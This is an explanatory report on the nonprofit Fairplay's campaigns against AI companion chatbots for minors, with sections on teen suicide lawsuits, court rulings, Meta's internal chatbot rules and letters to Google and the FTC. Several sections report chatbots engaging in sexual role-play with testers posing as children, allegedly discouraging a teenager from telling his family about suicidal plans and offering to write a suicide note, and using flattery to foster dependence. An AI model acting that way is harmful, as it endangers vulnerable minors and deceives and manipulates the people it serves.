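# Fairplay's campaigns against AI companion chatbots for minors

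## What is Fairplay, and why does it oppose AI companions for children?

Fairplay is a Boston-based US nonprofit that campaigns against marketing to children and against digital products it considers harmful to them. Since 2025 it has also campaigned against AI companions for minors (people under 18). An AI companion, or companion chatbot, is a chatbot designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant, often with its own name and personality. Fairplay wants companies to keep these chatbots away from minors or, failing that, to redesign them. Its main corporate targets have been Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. It has also cited the case of Character.AI, a companion app that Megan Garcia blames for the suicide of her 14-year-old son.

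### From toy advertising to chatbots

The group grew out of a protest in New York in 2000. Susan Linn, a psychologist, had learned that a trade magazine was giving out the Golden Marble Awards for advertising aimed at children. She and the Harvard psychiatrist Alvin Poussaint organized a demonstration outside the hotel hosting the ceremony. The group took the name Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood (CCFC), and its early campaigns targeted toys, videos and advertising in schools. According to Fairplay's anniversary annual report, *25 Years of Protecting Kids* (2025), the group got the Walt Disney Company to offer refunds in 2009 to parents who had bought "Baby Einstein" videos as educational products. Linn recalls in the same report that pressure from Disney then drove the staff out of the children's mental health center that had housed them.

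The group took the name Fairplay on June 23, 2021. In the announcement, its board chair, Angela Campbell, said the old name no longer fit because the group's advocacy had followed marketers onto phones and apps (Fairplay, 2021). It became an independent charity in 2023. Its stated mission has also changed. In CCFC's 2015 fundraising document, *Building for Our Future*, the mission was to help families by "limiting commercial access to kids"; today it is to eliminate the harmful business practices of "marketers and Big Tech". The older aim remains in Fairplay's *About — Who We Are*, where the group calls itself the only organization dedicated to ending marketing to children. Its executive director, Josh Golin, joined as an intern in 2003, according to Fairplay's *Staff* page, and succeeded Linn on July 1, 2015.

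Fairplay says it accepts no money from any corporation. In the year to June 2025 its income was $2.5 million, 72% of it from grants and 27% from individual donors, and it spent about $273,000 more than it took in. The Oak Foundation, one of its largest named donors, also paid for the campaign for online design rules that Fairplay launched along with its new name. Fairplay does accept money from fortunes made in technology, and its donors include Omidyar Network, which eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar set up. InfluenceWatch's *Fairplay*, a critical outside profile, calls the group "left-of-center". That label fits its chatbot coalition poorly, since the signatories named in Fairplay's *Over 80 organizations call on Meta to stop harming kids* (2025) include the conservative Heritage Foundation.

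Fairplay was campaigning against talking devices for children years before ChatGPT. In 2015 it attacked Hello Barbie, an internet-connected doll from the toymaker Mattel, as a threat to privacy and play. In 2017 Mattel scrapped Aristotle, an AI assistant for babies and young children, two days after Fairplay and a partner group delivered more than 20,000 petition signatures. A complaint from Fairplay and the Center for Digital Democracy led the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to reach a 2019 settlement with YouTube that limited data collection on children's channels. In 2021 Fairplay campaigned for six months against a version of Instagram for children. These are Fairplay's own accounts of its successes, and they differ slightly on Instagram. Fairplay writes in its annual report that Meta "abandoned" the children's version, but on its mission page it writes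 that the campaign led to a "pause".

Fairplay's largest effort in Congress has been the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill that would force social media companies to change design features such as infinite scrolling and rewards for time spent online. Fairplay lobbied for it together with ParentsSOS, a network of parents whose children died after being harmed online. The Senate passed the bill 91–3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. Senators reintroduced it in May 2025, and Fairplay's *Campaigns* page still lists its passage as a goal. Opponents include the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which argued that the bill would cut teenagers off from information and violate the First Amendment. Fairplay has applied KOSA's premise to chatbots, that the harm comes from a product's design and the company has to fix it.

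### How an AI companion works

A modern AI companion's replies come from a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text. At each turn, the software sends the model the conversation so far and instructions describing the character to play, and the model produces a plausible continuation. The persona is mostly text, though the company may add a face and a voice, and the same model can play a shy classmate or a homework tutor. The software also saves details the user has mentioned and sends them to the model later, so a reply on Thursday can refer to Monday's exam.

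Companies add many features to this base. Samia Firmino, who surveyed more than 100 companions and analyzed 11 in depth for a thesis, lists them in an interview for UNICEF, the UN children's agency (the full list is in Firmino and Vosloo (2025), *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots*). Users can choose a companion's looks and temperament and buy it flowers or chocolates. The apps send messages and voice notes unprompted, share AI-generated "selfies", hold live audio calls and describe the character's feelings. Unlike a human friend, who gets tired, disagrees and has other things to do, the apps are available at any hour and tend to reply with unconditional acceptance.

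Companies can profit from long use when users' attachment leads to renewed subscriptions, purchases, advertising or useful data. But every reply uses computing power, so a heavy user on a flat fee may lose the company money. Meta announced in October 2025 that from December 16 it would use people's conversations with its chatbots to personalize advertising. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and its allies asked the FTC to suspend the practice in their *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025). Old conversations may also have resale value. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, by the commentator Markus Brinsa, reports a $10 million offer in Character.AI's bankruptcy for a package that includes the app and its users' chat histories.

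Minors encounter AI companions in three main settings, which Olunrewaju also distinguishes in *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children*. Dedicated apps such as Character.AI are made for conversation with characters. Meta puts its personas inside Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp, so teenagers don't have to look for them. State attorneys general wrote that nearly a billion people use Meta's AI assistant each month, in a letter that the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) published. People use general assistants such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini mainly for questions, writing and schoolwork, but also confide in them. Firmino and Vosloo note that these assistants increasingly offer personal and relationship advice, although they start fewer conversations than dedicated companions do. OpenAI has since made a separate version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17,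 with stronger protections around suicide, self-harm and romantic chats, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026).

Fairplay does not always distinguish companion apps from general assistants. When Google announced a Gemini chatbot for children under 13, a statement from Fairplay (2025) quoted Golin accusing the big technology companies of an arms race to addict children to "their AI companions", though Google was not marketing Gemini as a friend. Fairplay can object to the purpose of a dedicated companion app, but for a general assistant it has to show that children will treat the product as a friend anyway.

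### The claims behind the campaign

Fairplay made its fullest case in May 2025, when it and its allies, more than 80 organizations in all, sent a letter to Meta (Fairplay, 2025). Most of its arguments there and elsewhere are factual claims that researchers could find to be wrong.

Fairplay's case depends heavily on the claim that children attach to human-like machines more easily than adults do. *Suspending Gemini Rollout Due to the AI Chatbot’s Unaddressed, Significant Risks* (2025), a letter to Google from EPIC and Fairplay, cites research in which children aged 3 to 10 tended to treat connected devices as people, and a study in which young children grew attached to smart speakers at home. Fairplay's advisory to parents, *AI Toys are NOT Safe for Kids* (2025), adds a finding that 75% of children aged 3 to 10 believed that Amazon's Alexa always tells the truth. The studies date from 2017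 and 2020, before ordinary families had chatbots that could hold long, personal conversations, so the effect may well be stronger today. Because these studies covered young children, Fairplay uses other evidence for teenagers in its letter to Meta. It cites a warning from the advocacy group Common Sense Media and studies of adults who became dependent on companions, and reasons that young people are less able to cope. That is plausible, but a direct test would follow teenagers and adults using the same product for some months.

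Golin also holds that companions "replace crucial human interaction", a claim he made when Fairplay released the letter to Meta. Fairplay was more careful when writing with EPIC, saying that attachment can disturb real-life contact and displace it "in extreme cases". The proposed mechanism is that a child whose companion never objects gets no practice in quarreling and making up. Firmino argues much the same. Still, in the advisory Fairplay concedes that "we do not yet know the repercussions" and that it is inferring them from research on child development. A survey showing that heavy users are lonelier would not settle the matter, since lonely children may be the ones who seek out a chatbot. This is the least supported of Fairplay's factual claims, and "replace" is too strong a word for it.

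The evidence that sexual and dangerous content reaches minors is much firmer. Reporters from The Wall Street Journal held hundreds of test conversations with Meta's chatbots and obtained sexual role-play even on an account registered to a 13-year-old. Firmino told the apps in her study that she was a child. Most of the responses raised serious safety concerns, and some became sexually explicit immediately. UNICEF's article also mentions reports of companions that dismissed a teenager's suicidal thoughts. These tests show what the products can do, but not how often children encounter it. One of Firmino's chatbots asked for the user's age, adjusted its replies and urged the user to report harmful behavior. Companies can evidently do better, so this claim, though strong, is a better argument for safety standards than for keeping minors out altogether.

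Fairplay also sees a financial motive. It contends that companies design companions to create "parasocial relationships", one-sided bonds like those viewers form with television stars, because such bonds keep people using the product. It has something close to inside evidence about Meta, since the Journal reported that the company loosened its limits on sexual content to make its chatbots more engaging, despite warnings from its own staff. For the wider industry, Fairplay cites a Harvard Business School study in which popular chatbots often manipulated users into continuing a conversation. The incentive exists wherever attention or attachment brings in revenue, but the Meta evidence doesn't show how strongly it affects a company that sells, say, a homework assistant to schools.

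Fairplay's last factual claim is that voluntary promises fail. It told Meta that no promises about safety, parental controls or guardrails would suffice. When Character.AI pledged in October 2025 to keep minors off its chatbots, Golin called the news "promising" but asked for laws to back it up. He said in Fairplay's *Statement on Character.AI’s Pledge to Prevent Kids from Using Its Chatbots* (2025) that companies like Instagram had "usually failed to live up to their promises". An audit of such pledges could test this claim, but Fairplay gives examples, chiefly Meta's, rather than a count. Fairplay's own history also complicates the claim, because Mattel dropped Aristotle and Meta halted the children's Instagram without a law forcing them to. However, outsiders can check whether a company has withdrawn a product much more easily than whether it is keeping a promise to run one safely.

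### Who has to prove what

Even if all of these claims were true, concluding that minors should have no AI companions would still require a judgment about risk and responsibility. Fairplay makes such a judgment when it calls companions "wholly inappropriate for minors", and another when it decides who should bear the burden of proof. Evidence can inform both judgments but can't settle them. EPIC and Fairplay asked Google to suspend Gemini for young children partly because of "the absence of evidence that these products are safe". They objected that Google had left it to parents to teach children to check Gemini's answers and to remind them that it is not human. They argued that Google should have to show that the product is safe, because it profits from the product and understands it best.

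*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warns against "moral panic" and blanket bans. It prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards against "documented harms", on the view that a ban also harms children who lose a useful tool. Fairplay and Ambrose could agree on every study and still disagree about whether, while the evidence is incomplete, it is worse to allow a harmful product or ban a useful one. Fairplay's rule seems better for young children and for apps that offer only companionship, where children lose little by waiting. It is harder to defend for a 16-year-old who uses a general assistant to learn chemistry.

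In *I gave my kids iPads with every safety setting turned on*, published in Newsweek, Redeker (2026) recounts how an advertisement for an "AI friend" app appeared in a marble game that her daughter, then about 7, was playing. The girl wanted the app so that she could talk to it about her day "when you're not around", although her mother stays at home. Both sides can use this episode, because the parental controls worked in that the download needed Redeker's approval, but they did nothing to stop the advertisement.

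Fairplay's chatbot work is now part of a wider campaign, which Fairplay's *Childhood Made by Humans* describes as an effort to have people, not AI companies, shape childhood. The campaign also covers AI-made videos on YouTube, AI toys, and a call for schools to pause generative AI for five years. In November 2026, Fairplay and its allies asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys (Fairplay, *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop*, 2026). The campaign's main proposal on chatbots is a model bill that would hold companies liable for the harm their chatbots cause, much like the maker of a faulty airbag, but would not outlaw the chatbots. This is a milder demand than the one Fairplay had made of Meta, which was a complete halt for minors.

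## What do the teenagers' deaths and the lawsuits show?

Families were suing chatbot companies over harm to their children before Fairplay proposed a bill on liability. The best-known suits concern three teenagers who died by suicide and a boy who survived. Much of what the public knows about these cases is allegation, because most of it comes from the parents, through court papers and, for three of the families, sworn testimony to a Senate subcommittee on September 16, 2025.

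### Four families' accounts

Sewell Setzer III, from Florida, was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. At the time, app stores rated it suitable for ages 12 and up. He talked mainly with characters modeled on the television series *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone, quit the basketball team and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters. A therapist who didn't know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later, exchanged messages with the character about coming home to her, and took his own life moments later.

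Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, blames the app's design as well as its messages. When Sewell confided suicidal thoughts, she writes, the chatbot never told him that it wasn't human and that he should talk to someone who was, and the app had no way to alert an adult. In October 2024 she sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. She also sued Google, which had supplied computing power and later licensed the company's model and rehired the founders. Her claims include strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. Character Technologies replied that the suit would punish "expressive content" and violate its users' rights. Google denied any role in the death.

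On the day of the Senate hearing, another couple sued Character.AI over the suicide of their 13-year-old child, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The parents of the child, Juliana Peralta, allege that she told a character about her suicidal thoughts and that the app neither alerted them nor stopped the conversation. After the hearing, Character.AI said it was "saddened" by the losses of the families who had testified (Fortune, 2025).

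Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, used ChatGPT, a general assistant. His father, Matthew, thought it was a study tool. In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Matthew Raine (2025) describes how it became his son's confidant and then a "suicide coach". In the messages he quotes, ChatGPT claimed to know Adam better than his brother did, discouraged him from letting his family discover his intentions, and offered to write a suicide note. By Raine's count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did.

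The Raines sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death and product liability. OpenAI told NPR after the hearing that it was building age prediction and parental controls, according to The Public's Radio. In its court answer that November, it denied causing Adam's death and argued that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. That figure and Raine's count can both be true. Raine writes that hotline information appeared while ChatGPT went on discussing methods, so much of the dispute is over whether a warning is enough if the conversation continues.

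The mother who testified as "Jane Doe" lives in East Texas, and her son, who has autism, is alive. She also sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in 2024, alleging that Character.AI was a defective product. She told the Senate Judiciary Committee that within months of downloading the app, her son had panic attacks and paranoia, harmed himself and lost 20 pounds (*Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025). He now lives in a treatment center. She said she found sexual messages on his phone, along with messages encouraging him to hurt himself and suggesting that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. The psychologist Mitch Prinstein quotes a message that is less direct than her summary. After mentioning news of children killing abusive parents, it continued, "stuff like this makes me understand a little bit why it happens" (Prinstein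 (2025), in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*).

Doe had already set screen-time limits and parental controls, and her son had no social media. Her experience counts against relying on such controls as the main protection. She also testified that the company forced her into arbitration, a private process without a jury, under terms her son had supposedly accepted at 15. She said those terms capped the company's liability at $100.

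Fairplay appears to have had no part in these suits. It was not a party to Garcia's case, and in its statements on Character.AI it credits parents and claims no role in the litigation. Garcia did support Fairplay's letter to Meta.

### Speech or a defective product?

Character Technologies asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss Garcia's suit before trial. It argued mainly that its chatbots' output is speech protected by the First Amendment, and that its app is a service, to which product liability does not apply. Judge Anne Conway ruled on May 21, 2025, in an order that Garcia attached to her testimony. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a valid claim, so Conway made no finding about what caused Sewell's death.

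The company's speech argument relied on its users' right to receive what the chatbots write. Conway let it invoke that right, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller defend its customers' rights. But the company still had to show that the output was speech. It compared its chatbots to characters in video games, which are protected by the First Amendment. Conway replied that games have this protection because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and music, and that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model also communicate ideas.

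Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett. Barrett reasoned that if a company writes an algorithm to remove posts that take a certain position, the algorithm carries out people's choice about what to express. If the company leaves the decision to an AI model, it is less clear that any person has chosen a message. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case, and she was "not prepared" to hold that it was speech "at this stage".

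Conway also had to decide whether Garcia could sue under strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Courts have generally refused to extend this rule to ideas, words and images, so a publisher may have to pay for a poisonous binding but not for a plot that a reader copies. Conway followed a Florida case in which a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft hit someone, allegedly because Lyft's app had distracted the driver. The court in that case treated the app as a product because the complaint was about its design, not about any idea in it. By the same reasoning, Garcia could bring product claims over the lack of age checks and reporting tools, users' inability to exclude indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms, but not over the ideas that the characters expressed.

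This distinction works well for an age check, which a company can add without changing any conversation, but less well for mannerisms, which are design choices that consist of words. Character.AI's characters typed "uhm" and, Garcia alleged, often insisted that they were real people. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. But every conversation with a chatbot is possible only because of some design, so a court that took this reasoning far enough could treat almost any output as a defect. A narrower reading would limit product claims to things like age checks and reporting tools, and much of Garcia's case would survive it.

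Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was directed at Sewell, and Garcia was not present. She kept Google in the case based on allegations that it made a component and was an accomplice that knew of the dangers. She postponed deciding whether a Florida court had authority over the two founders.

Free-speech advocates objected to Conway's ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by a group that litigates for free expression, calls her First Amendment analysis "cursory". *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, argues that she was wrong. The critics have a good deal of precedent, since courts have often dismissed suits that blamed media companies for a minor's suicide or killing, a point that AEI also makes in an article on the company's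 defense. But those cases mostly concerned works that people had written, while Conway's doubt was about text that nobody wrote. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman drew attention to the words "at this stage". MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that Character.AI would have another chance to argue the point after both sides had gathered evidence, but the parties settled first.

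### The settlement and the suits still open

Court filings in January 2026 disclosed that Google and Character.AI had agreed to settle with families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, including Garcia's. The terms are not public. The settlements do not establish that the app was defective or caused a death, and they do not clear the companies. Defendants may settle because they expect to lose, or to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial even when the claim is weak. Conway's ruling remains the opinion of one trial judge, which other courts may follow or ignore.

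Fairplay's policy counsel, Haley Hinkle, was pleased that the families had received "some small measure of justice" but did not want anyone to think the settlement had resolved the problem. In Fairplay's *Statement on Google and Character.AI Settlement with Families* (2026), she urged Congress to legislate instead of waiting for the courts or for more deaths. Her argument holds regardless of who would have won, because private suits begin after someone has been hurt and a confidential settlement sets no rule for other companies.

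In early 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI from around California and paused them until a trial judge was assigned (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). Coordination lets the plaintiffs share the work before trial. The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists the Raines' suit among them. All the cases concern GPT-4o, the model Adam used, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. Only some are about minors. Of the eight cases that the original petition described, two were about minors, Adam and a 17-year-old, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

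On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is deception. The states allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They also accuse it of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. A deception claim may be easier to win than Garcia's would have been, because the state doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. Private plaintiffs filed four more suits the same week, and their lawyers expected these to join the coordinated cases in San Francisco.

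In November 2026, Google also faced a suit alleging that its chatbot Gemini had helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide (Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026)). Fairplay had asked Google to keep Gemini from younger children.

### Character.AI's ban on minors

Character.AI changed its product before it settled. On October 29, 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. Before that date, it would limit their chats to two hours a day and then reduce the limit. It also promised to estimate or check users' ages, known as age assurance, and to offer teenagers other features, such as making videos and stories.

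Golin called this "promising" but said it needed legal backing. He welcomed what he took to be an admission that "relational chatbots are not safe for minors", wanted to know how the age checks would work, and thanked Garcia and other parents for bringing the change about (Fairplay). The admission is partly his interpretation, since a company facing several lawsuits has reason to withdraw a product from minors whether or not it thinks the product is unsafe.

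There is little evidence on how well the ban works. Kentucky's attorney general has sued Character.AI over conversations from 2025, some allegedly with children, in which chatbots encouraged users to starve or injure themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the behavior and notes that the company had since added safety measures. The result is mildly encouraging about the content of the chats, but it comes from one reporter's informal test and doesn't show whether a 15-year-old can get past the age check. Testing that directly would require accounts that behave like a teenager's and claim to belong to an adult.

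The ban also depends on the company's survival. Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer, after what it called "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). A new owner could abandon the ban, since Character.AI adopted it voluntarily. This risk supports Golin's demand for a law more strongly than the broken promises he cited at the time.

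### How common is the harm, and what causes it?

Lawsuits can't show how often chatbots harm teenagers, because people sue only when they believe harm has occurred. They can also make coincidence look like cause. Raine told senators that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had estimated that 1,500 people a week might discuss suicide with ChatGPT before killing themselves. Altman calculated this by multiplying the number of suicides worldwide by the rough share of people who use ChatGPT. That method would produce a large number for any popular product, whether the product raised the risk of suicide, lowered it or had no effect.

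Chat logs are useful evidence because they record what the chatbot wrote to a particular child, but they can't show what the child would have done without it. A civil jury doesn't need certainty, so it can decide that a chatbot probably contributed to one death even if researchers don't know how many other deaths chatbots have contributed to.

The main American figure on use comes from Common Sense Media's nationally representative 2025 survey, which found that 72% of teenagers had used AI companions and over half used them regularly (Torney (2025), in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*). At the hearing, Torney rounded this up to three in four teenagers who "are already using" companions. That is a stronger claim, because the 72% includes teenagers who tried one and stopped. Use is common enough that if even a small fraction of users came to serious harm, many children would be affected,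 but the survey can't show what that fraction is.

Common Sense Media also tested the products with a mental health laboratory at Stanford Medicine. Its testers opened accounts as 14-year-olds and brought up self-harm, eating disorders, sex and other dangerous subjects. Meta AI gave an appropriate crisis response in only about one in five conversations in which testers clearly mentioned suicide or self-harm. It also took part in planning a joint suicide and raised the subject again in later conversations. The Washington Post reviewed the tests and reproduced many of the results. Torney reports that similar failures were still occurring on September 12, 2025, after Meta had said it had fixed the problems.

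The tests are strong evidence that Meta's safeguards were inadequate. Testers could check exactly what the product did and see that it was wrong without relying on a theory of adolescent development. But they were looking for failures, so we can't infer from their results how often an ordinary teenager would encounter one, or what happens to teenagers who do. A later version might also do better or worse.

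The claim that companions make teenagers lonelier has weaker support. Prinstein, who represented the American Psychological Association, described a cycle in which teenagers who find friendship difficult retreat to a chatbot, get less practice with people, and find friendship harder still. He reported that studies of adolescents at a single point in time consistently link AI companionship to greater loneliness and worse mental health. He acknowledged that some research on adults has found short-term relief from loneliness, but said that other studies, which followed people over time, found that loneliness got worse.

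Prinstein's testimony cites only one source for all of these findings, an unpublished manuscript whose title refers to "young adults". He counts people up to about 25 as adolescents, which may explain why he cites it, but a study of 22-year-olds is a poor guide to 13-year-olds. The two works he cites for his claim that children trust AI more than they trust their parents and teachers also fit the claim poorly. One is about social media and mental health, judging by its title, and the other offers advice to parents and educators of young children.

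Even a large survey of minors would not show whether chatbots make teenagers lonely or lonely teenagers seek out chatbots. Measuring the same teenagers' loneliness before and after they started using a companion chatbot would be more informative, and a trial that asked some existing users to stop for a few weeks would be better still.

Prinstein argues that lawmakers need not wait for long-term studies, because decades of research already show how much children depend on relationships with other people. This is a reasonable argument for caution, especially with young children, but it is weaker when applied to a particular product, since a teenager who talks to a chatbot for ten minutes after an evening with friends has not lost much practice at friendship.

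## What did Fairplay ask of Meta, Google and the Federal Trade Commission, and what followed?

In May 2025, Fairplay asked Meta to withdraw AI companions from everyone under 18 and asked Google to keep Gemini away from children under 13. This was before the Raines sued OpenAI and before the Senate hearing on chatbots. Fairplay also joined EPIC in asking the FTC to investigate Google. Meta suspended its AI characters for teenagers in January 2026, but by then it had come under pressure from senators and state attorneys general, and over a leaked rulebook.

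### The letter to Meta

The campaign against Meta grew out of tests that The Wall Street Journal published on April 26, 2025. The reporters tried personas that Meta had made, some with celebrities' voices, and user-made personas that Meta recommended as popular. The South Carolina Attorney General and 27 other state offices later summarized the results in a letter to Meta. Several of Meta's own personas and most of the user-made ones engaged in sexual scenarios with adults, and some did so with testers who said they were children. A persona with the voice of the wrestler John Cena began a graphic scene with a tester posing as a 14-year-old girl. Other personas played children in sexual role-play with adults. Meta's guide to generative AI for parents did not mention romantic role-play.

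Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, reacted first, telling Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to stop deploying chatbots that could have sexual or romantic conversations with minors. Meta could have met that demand with a filter that worked. On May 7, Fairplay's coalition went further and asked Meta to withdraw products. It wanted the company to immediately stop offering AI companions to users under 18, whatever the conversations were about, and to remove every companion that imitates a child or teenager, for users of any age.

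Fairplay and its allies devoted much of the letter to Meta's record, drawing on a lawsuit in which Massachusetts accuses Meta of harming young Instagram users. The state alleges that Meta, in an internal document called "Teen Fundamentals", looked for growth in the vulnerabilities of the teenage brain, such as its attraction to novelty and reward. It also alleges that Meta's leaders backed plastic surgery filters for teenagers despite internal research on the filters' harms. The allegations concern a different product, but they bear on whether Meta listens to warnings from its own staff. The Journal had reported that employees also objected to the companions, and that one wrote that Meta should not test them on "youth whose brains are still not fully developed". This record is a good reason to distrust another promise from Meta, but it would not justify stopping a more careful company from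 offering companions to teenagers. The coalition relied on its broader claim about emotional dependence to justify that wider restriction.

The demand about chatbots that imitate minors has a different basis because it mainly concerns adult users. The attorneys general feared that such personas let adults practice grooming. But the coalition's wording extends well beyond the sexual role-play that the Journal found, to any companion that simulates a child, which would include a 12-year-old detective in an adventure story.

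The signatories ranged from the Heritage Foundation to Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group. They also included opponents of pornography and trafficking, mental health charities, the Young People's Alliance, and groups such as Encode AI that work on AI policy in general. The letter probably attracted this range of groups partly because it dealt with one company's products for minors and didn't ask them to agree on a law. Fairplay's communications director, Ashwin Verghese, put the same demands in *TELL ZUCKERBERG*, a petition for the public to sign.

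On May 27 the offices of the 28 attorneys general also wrote to Meta, asking, among other things, whether it had removed safeguards to allow sexual role-play and whether it would end such role-play for minors. They relied on the Journal's reporting and did not mention Fairplay. Six House Democrats sent Meta a letter too. A press release from Representative Kathy Castor's office, *U.S. Rep. Kathy Castor Leads Colleagues in Urging Meta Halt Deployment*, repeats both of the coalition's demands almost word for word. Bakich (2025), in *Castor Urges Meta to Halt Deployment of AI Companions for Kids*, attributes the Democrats' letter to the Journal's investigation. The Democrats probably drew on the Journal for the facts and on Fairplay's coalition for the wording.

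### Gemini for children under 13

In early May 2025, Google emailed parents who used Family Link, its system for managing children's accounts, that their children would soon have access to Gemini. Children could use it for homework or to make up stories, songs and poetry, according to The Record's *New Google program targeting children with AI chatbot*. Google warned in the email that Gemini could make mistakes and that children might see content their parents wouldn't want them to. Parents could turn Gemini off, and Google would notify them when a child first used it.

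Golin responded on May 2 with a Fairplay statement calling on lawmakers to prohibit AI companions for children. On May 21, EPIC and Fairplay led a coalition that sent one letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and another to the FTC. Fairplay's *Advocates, child development experts urge Google to halt Gemini AI rollout* (2025) lists the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and the MIT professor Sherry Turkle among the experts who signed the letter to Pichai.

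In that letter, EPIC and Fairplay asked Google to suspend the rollout. They supported the request partly by noting that Gemini, when asked whether it posed risks to children, listed many of the harms they feared. That answer is not evidence that the risks are real, because a language model can produce a plausible list of risks for almost any product.

The legal argument in the letter to the FTC was based on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which applies when an online service knows that it is collecting personal information from children under 13. Before collecting anything, the service must notify parents directly and obtain "verifiable parental consent", which requires a reasonable effort to check that the person consenting is the parent. The service must ask for consent again if it makes a material change to what it collects or how it uses the data.

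EPIC's *Potential COPPA Violations in Google’s Rollout of AI Chatbot Gemini to Children* (2025) applies these rules to Google's email. Google would have known the users' ages, since it was opening Gemini to accounts that parents managed for children under 13. Those parents might have consented to Google's earlier services, but the coalition argued that a chatbot was a material change, partly because children were very likely to tell it personal things. It said Google therefore needed new consent before a child's first conversation. Google instead planned to give access unless a parent objected. A parent who never opened the email would not have consented, and by the time Google reported a child's first use, it would already have collected some of the child's words.

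This argument is strong if Gemini was a material change. The coalition called it "a clear example" of one but did not compare what parents had already accepted with what Gemini would collect, and Google might have replied that the original consent was broad enough. Even a complete win under COPPA would have given Fairplay only part of what it wanted, because the law would have allowed the rollout if Google had obtained proper consent from each parent, however attached children became to the chatbot.

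Google declined to comment to The Record. It had already promised not to train its AI on children's data, but the coalition objected that this promise did not rule out other internal uses or sharing the data with third parties. The rollout had probably begun by the time the coalition wrote, since its letter to the FTC describes Gemini as already available to children. There is no public sign that Google suspended the rollout or that the FTC opened the investigation the coalition requested.

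### What Meta's own rules allowed

On August 14, 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The roughly 200-page document set out which chatbot replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it, according to the Reuters story published in Dawn as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025).

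The standards permitted romantic or sensual conversations with a child. They also allowed a chatbot to praise a child's attractiveness, and gave an example about an eight-year-old, but forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters sent questions in early August, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples erroneous and said they contradicted Meta's policies, which prohibited sexualized role-play between adults and minors. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta declined to release the revised document.

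The document damaged Meta's defense in a way the Journal's tests had not, because a company can blame a bad test result on a failed filter, but Meta had written down that such replies were acceptable. Stone's explanation is hard to reconcile with approval by several departments, although people do sign long documents without reading every example. The standards don't show how often chatbots sent such messages to real children, and they included a warning that an acceptable reply was not necessarily a preferred one.

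Within days, a group of senators including Brian Schatz, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley and Katie Britt, both Republicans, wrote to Zuckerberg (Chalfant, 2025, *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots*). They asked, among other things, how long Meta thought a minor should spend with its chatbots (U.S. Senate, 2025). A Senate subcommittee opened an investigation that month, and Hawley told Zuckerberg in September that testimony had since widened it (Hawley, 2025). Forty-four attorneys general mentioned Reuters' findings in a letter to AI companies, published by their national association (NAAG, 2025).

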